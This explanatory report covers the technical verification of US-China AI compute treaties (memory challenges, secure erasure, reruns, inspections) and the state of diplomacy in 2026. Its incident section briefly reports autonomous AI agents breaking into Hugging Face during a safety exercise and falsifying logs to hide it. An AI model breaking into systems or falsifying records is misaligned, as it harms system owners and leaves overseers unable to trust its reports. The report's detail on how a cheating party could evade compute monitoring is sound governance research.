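In a memory challenge, the Verifier asks a machine for random pieces of data that should be in the machine's memory and times the replies. According to figures collected in the working draft from MIRI, a server reads its own main memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds. Fetching the data from another server over a fast network takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, and reading it from a very fast disk takes about 3,000. With suitable software, the timing varies by roughly 100 nanoseconds, so the Verifier should be able to detect when the data came from another server or a disk.

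The Verifier can use such challenges to confirm that a declared model is where the Prover says it is. It can also show that a machine has no free memory by first having the Prover fill all of it with known data. If the Prover kept 10 of the 800 terabytes for a secret model, the Verifier would need about 240 random challenges to have a 95 per cent chance of requesting data that the secret model had displaced.

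The main weakness is the fast links between machines. The chips in a rack can read one another's memory so quickly that a timer outside the rack may not distinguish this from chips reading their own memory. The Verifier then has to treat the whole rack as a single memory. MIRI's draft reports no demonstration that a timer on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most earlier systems put the timer much closer. In one system for mobile phones, the preferred location was the SIM card, because delays on the network varied too much.

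*notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests asking a chip questions whose answers depend on nearly all of its memory. An H100 can read all of its memory in about 0.03 seconds but needs 0.1 seconds to fetch 1 per cent of that data from disk, according to the note's rounded figures. The note is unpolished by its own description, reports no tests, and leaves out links between chips, which are much faster than a disk.

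### Filling the memory with noise

The Prover wipes a machine by overwriting all of its memory with random-looking data, and the Verifier then checks random locations. The data must be incompressible, or the Prover could compress it and keep some memory free. Computer scientists call this a proof of secure erasure. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the first software version to Perito and Tsudik in 2010. Until 2019, all such protocols assumed that the machine could not communicate with anyone else during the test.

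*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), by Bursuc and colleagues, replaces the assumption that the device is isolated with a time limit too short for a distant helper to answer. In a data centre, however, the helper may be the next server in the rack, which might be close enough to answer in time.

Sending the data from outside is slow. Filling the roughly 500 terabytes of memory and disks in a large rack over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* therefore uses Bursuc and colleagues' method, in which the Verifier sends only a short seed and the machine generates the data itself. Each memory location gets a label:

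*L*(*n*) = H(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*pₖ*))

H is a hash function, *n* is the location's number, and *p*₁ to *pₖ* are earlier locations in a fixed network. If the Prover throws a label away, it has to recompute many earlier ones to get it back. In Amodo's tests, a server's processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, and recovering a missing label took at least 65,536. The Prover therefore could not recover a label within the one-millisecond round trip that Amodo assumed.

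That assumption is conservative about recomputing, but a one-millisecond limit would give the Prover hundreds of times longer than it needs to fetch a label from another server. The Verifier would have to set a much shorter limit, disconnect the machines, or wipe them all at once. Amodo also calls for wiping every memory and disk in a system together, because the Prover could otherwise move the secret data around before the wipe.

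### Results on real machines

Amodo first wiped a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. Amodo's program overwrote more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. The remaining memory held the operating system, which has to keep running during the wipe.

Amodo then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. With one large network of labels, filling 130 gibibytes would have taken about 61 hours, because the method calculates about 2,000 temporary labels for each one it keeps. Dividing the memory into many small networks made the filling much faster. The measurements imply that wiping a tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. MIRI's draft similarly gives tens of minutes for all the fast memory in a pod. Amodo corrected its first published results, which left out part of the security requirement, and has not yet published timings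 for the challenges.

Disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte drive was rated at 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and took roughly an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that speed, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than a day, although writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this.

A weekly memory wipe that takes 43 minutes would use 0.4 per cent of an operator's chip time, and one that takes 24 hours would use 14 per cent. Joshua Clymer proposed wiping memory far more often, every few minutes, to detect hidden reinforcement learning.

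### What accounting and wiping leave room for

A wipe limits how long secret work can continue, so the Verifier can tolerate more uncertainty about utilisation. In the first example, ten percentage points of uncertainty left room for 3.2 × 10^25 secret operations a year. If inspectors wiped the whole site every week, the Prover would have to start again each time and could hide only about 6 × 10^23 operations between wipes, or 6 per cent of the treaty's limit.

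Wiping memory works only if it leaves no useful data behind. The disks of a single GB200 system could hold the trillion-weight model and its optimiser state, so wiping only the fast memory would achieve little unless inspectors also disconnected the disks. Amodo is considering data centres that keep storage separate from the chips.

Small amounts of unwiped memory can also add up across a site. Amodo expects that less than one gibibyte of a system's memory will be impossible to wipe. If that holds for each of the site's 1,250 eight-chip servers, the total could be up to 1.3 terabytes, enough to store a model with more than 600 billion weights at two bytes each. Network switches have memory too, and nobody has yet shown how to wipe it.

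After each wipe, the operator has to reload its declared models and software, and could hide a secret model among them. The reloaded files would therefore have to pass through a network tap.

Work that finishes between wipes would still fit. At 6 × 10^23 operations a week, a Prover could train a model using twice the computation that GPT-3's training took and use it until the next wipe, or fine-tune a stronger declared model for a prohibited purpose. Power sensors might catch some of this, as Kimpson did when training alternated with declared work on a single chip. Sensors would help much less if the Prover gave a declared model a forbidden task, because the model would already be in memory, the extra work would take little time, and the chip would be doing the same kind of computation as for any other customer.

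## Would rival states accept these checks, and how soon could they be built?

As of late November 2026, there was no public record of an agreement between the United States and China to let either side monitor the other's chips, data centres or training runs. Some researchers think the tools are good enough for the two countries to start now if they wanted to, while others expect about five more years of work. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what inspectors would have to prove and how much the Prover would let them see.

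### Estimates of readiness

Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of AI agreement by whether states could verify them:

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
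| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that gives away knowledge or chips has to accept that the other side may misuse them.

These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss, that better algorithms may rapidly reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and that treaties may have to cover military and intelligence work. A treaty that excluded the most secret facilities might be easier to verify.

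*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an AI Frontiers article, argues that a joint slowdown is already technically possible and that only political will is uncertain. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion about its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training.

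Both plans can work with simpler instruments. If a treaty bans large training runs altogether, inspectors need only evidence that none is taking place, not a trustworthy account of what each run contained. The AI Frontiers article also proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them about their projects, and examine the hardware by hand. A state that accepted these inspections would have less need for a gateway that reveals only hashes.

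The inspectors would still need special tools. Without them, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing. The Initiative considers privacy-preserving checks possible today, but only on a limited scale and for computations that are not very sensitive. Checking the most sensitive work would first require serious investment in data-centre security.

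Researchers who assume that the Prover is a capable state trying to cheat give more pessimistic estimates. Baker and colleagues expect such a state to find ways around all three technical layers until research advances. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, requires that hidden channels keep less than 0.01 per cent of their capacity when outputs are recomputed. He knew of no demonstration that met his thresholds. The test by Rinberg and colleagues leaves up to 0.5 per cent, fifty times his limit.

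Researchers also disagree about what to build first. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's paper warns that indirect methods are hard to make robust against an adversary, especially as training becomes more efficient and easier to distribute. It recommends early research on secure chips, which Cankaya would make a low priority. Scher and Thiergart say that partial reruns in a facility both sides trust would be difficult.

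Cankaya's equipment is meant to be installed within weeks or months and to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware's price, ideally less than 1 per cent. The cost estimates in earlier sections suggest that the 10 per cent limit is just about realistic. Taps at the edge, on the storage network and between chips would add roughly 0.6 to 2.5 per cent, including shielding. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the three clusters for reruns would need about 900, adding another 9 per cent. The total would be between 10 and 12 per cent, before paying for guards and inspectors, though more frequent checkpoints would allow smaller clusters.

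The time target is harder to assess because nobody has installed the whole system in a working data centre. Parts that need a manufacturer's help, such as taps for copper cables, would miss the target.

### Who is building the equipment?

Very few people work on these instruments. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley of about 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, initiated the workshop. The participants mostly agreed on a first version to build, which combines devices added to the data centre with a sealed cluster for reruns.

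The participants also discussed small demonstrations made from parts already on sale. A network tap, for example, could use either a programmable network card, which is easier to experiment with, or a reconfigurable chip, which offers better security. Cankaya describes the field as short of skilled people and money. The participants disagreed about whether finished equipment would change political leaders' minds. Some thought it would remove the most common argument for racing ahead, which is that a rival would not stop. Others thought governments currently see more to gain than to lose from faster AI and would continue anyway.

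According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to fund tools for deliberately pacing frontier development. Amodo builds verification prototypes, so it would benefit from such funding.

The US government spends little even on testing its own companies' models. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts the annual budget of CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, at $15 million, less than the price of four racks of leading AI chips. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, although British developers released one notable model last year and American developers released 59. China has no specialised central body, and several ministries and agencies share the work. Developing instruments to inspect a rival's data centre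 would be an additional task for any of these agencies.

### Does more assurance mean fewer secrets?

States might refuse to admit these instruments even once they are finished. An article in the defence and foreign policy magazine War on the Rocks gives the example of the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could reassure one side, but they also gave it a chance to spy on the other. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

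Neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a calculation. Suppose 20 suspicious tremors occurred in a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspecting three at random would give a 15 per cent chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would give a 35 per cent chance. Seismology could not settle how much uncertainty the two governments should accept.

The article applies this to a treaty much like the one in the running example, in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a Verifier might ask about chip inventories, network connections, traffic and the computations being run. The answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. Nuclear missiles in silos are easier to verify because they are large,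 fixed and separate from civilian activity. AI data centres are also large and visible, but the same chips can switch between commercial and intelligence work within a day.

The article's main claim is that these problems make one another worse. Better analysis helps a Verifier find a secret run, but also helps the Verifier draw conclusions from harmless-looking records. The Prover therefore has to consider what a rival might learn from stored data in ten years, with much better AI. If the Prover responds by disclosing less, opponents of the treaty in the other country can use the added uncertainty to demand more access.

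Supporters of verification reply that cryptography can prove compliance without revealing secrets. This argument has backers in both the United States and China. It appears in an article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, and in Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on the website of Tsinghua University's security centre.

This reply is fairly convincing for the contents of files, provided the equipment works as designed. If the Verifier in the running example challenges 300 segments and all of them pass, it learns almost nothing about the model. An AI treaty could therefore allow far more checks than a test ban could allow visits.

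The reply is weaker for information that isn't in the files. In the example, the Prover sends the Verifier a hash about every four minutes during training. The hashes are unreadable, but a two-hour gap between them shows that the cluster broke down and took two hours to repair. After a month, the Verifier would know how reliable the cluster is and how fast it trains. The War on the Rocks article says a rival could infer this kind of information, such as patterns of outages and the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, from simple reports of compliance.

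The Prover could hide the gaps by combining all of a day's hashes into one and sending it at midnight, but this would weaken the check. The Prover would have until midnight to alter the day's records, and the Verifier would lose the timing clue described earlier, which can show that the chips had time for other work.

A sealed on-site device could reduce this trade-off. It would receive each hash immediately, record the time, and report only whether the timing was consistent with the declaration. Both sides would have to trust the device, or each supply one and compare the results, as in Cankaya's evaluation environment. The treaty would also depend on one more piece of equipment that a rival might rig.

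Any verification design will reveal some information. A treaty that requires advance declarations, for example, is meant to tell each side when the other is about to start a large training run. The War on the Rocks article calls for "filterability", meaning that the parties can separate evidence of compliance from other information and that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article says the idea that AI monitoring could achieve this against a state is conjecture.

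### When a check fails

A mismatch between a rerun and the Prover's record may point to cheating, but a faulty chip or a bug could also cause one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 undetected hardware faults over a large run. If each fault affected a different segment of the example's 10,000, and the Verifier required an exact match, 1 to 10 per cent of an honest Prover's segments would fail. With 300 random reruns, the Verifier would find 3 to 30 mismatches. A Prover that had falsified 1 per cent of its segments would add about three more, which would be hard to notice.

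The Verifier therefore has to look at what kind of mismatch it has found. Further reruns can separate some causes.

| Cause | What further reruns would show | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault in a chip | All reruns agree with one another but not with the record | Isolated errors, at about the rate usual for that hardware |
| Permanently defective chip | Only that chip reproduces the recorded result | Errors in other work on the same chip |
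| Software bug or unrecorded setting | The recorded result returns once both sides use the same version and settings | The same mismatch in other runs with that software |
| Falsified record | All reruns agree with one another but not with the record | Repeated changes in one direction, or power and traffic readings that fit no declared work |

If a repeated calculation gives a different result from the record, the parties would need other evidence to tell whether the cause was a temporary fault or falsification. A careful forger would try to keep false entries as rare and scattered as real faults. As with rounding differences, the parties would have to measure the normal fault rate beforehand, and they could then investigate if mismatches were well above that rate.

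Rival states would also have to agree on who investigates suspected violations. In the War on the Rocks example, a jointly governed secretariat compares records of chip use with inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat asks for managed access, an arms control term for visits in which the host may cover up unrelated secrets. The parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

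Such an investigation could begin with a second rerun, then move to nearby segments and readings from other instruments, and end with a visit. Each stage needs a deadline. If three stages took ten days each, a secret month-long run that began on the day of the first mismatch would be finished by the time the inspectors reached a conclusion. The treaty could require the Prover to pause the suspicious run during the investigation, but a dishonest Verifier could then interrupt a rival's training by raising false alarms. A yearly limit on pauses would help, but the number would be a political choice, like the number of inspections in 1963.

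Governments already face a related problem with accidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If something similar hit an American or Chinese government system, that government would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

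*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, borrows its format from an existing US-China agreement on military encounters at sea. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the process would include consultation and review after an incident. The proposal covers incidents rather than treaty violations, but a dispute over a failed rerun would need similar people and procedures.

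### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024, then none for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. China announced this as a formal result of the summit, but the US at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

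The first written commitments came from Trump and Xi's summit in Washington in late September. The Chinese foreign ministry said that the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House described the results in similar terms but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither description includes inspections or limits on training.

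Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two governments would have to agree which ones to pass on. No US federal law requires such reports, according to Lee and Hedlin. The treaty in the War on the Rocks example would demand much more, because national law would require companies to keep tamper-evident records of their chips' work.

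Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind services offered to the public, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. But current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. A foreign inspector would be asking for more access than any outside evaluator in China is entitled to.

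Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report. The next day, Trump told reporters that the two would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when negotiations would take place.

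US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Harack and colleagues consider AI-enabled weapons the hardest subject to verify, even after five years of work.

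Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. That is close to the first row of Harack and colleagues' table, which governments could verify today. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommended a similar approach, in which states would share limited information about emerging threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities, partly through unofficial meetings of experts.

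A treaty on training runs would face much stronger resistance. Beijing has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The Korea Times opinion column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) recounts a warning from an account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. If a limit on training took effect while American models were ahead, Beijing could see it as another measure that would keep China from catching up.

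The United States has its own reasons to refuse these checks. Trump has said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A state that expects its next model to give it a lasting lead would also gain little from warning a rival about it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

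Some Chinese and Western researchers are nevertheless preparing for one together. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve authors from China, the United States and other countries. They draw on past cooperation and discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and still need research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

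The paper is notable because Cankaya's account of the Berkeley workshop had described a Chinese research community for treaty verification as "essentially nonexistent". Joint research also has a precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). An AI version could start with a small cluster training a public model, so that each side could try to cheat and to catch the other without risking any secrets.
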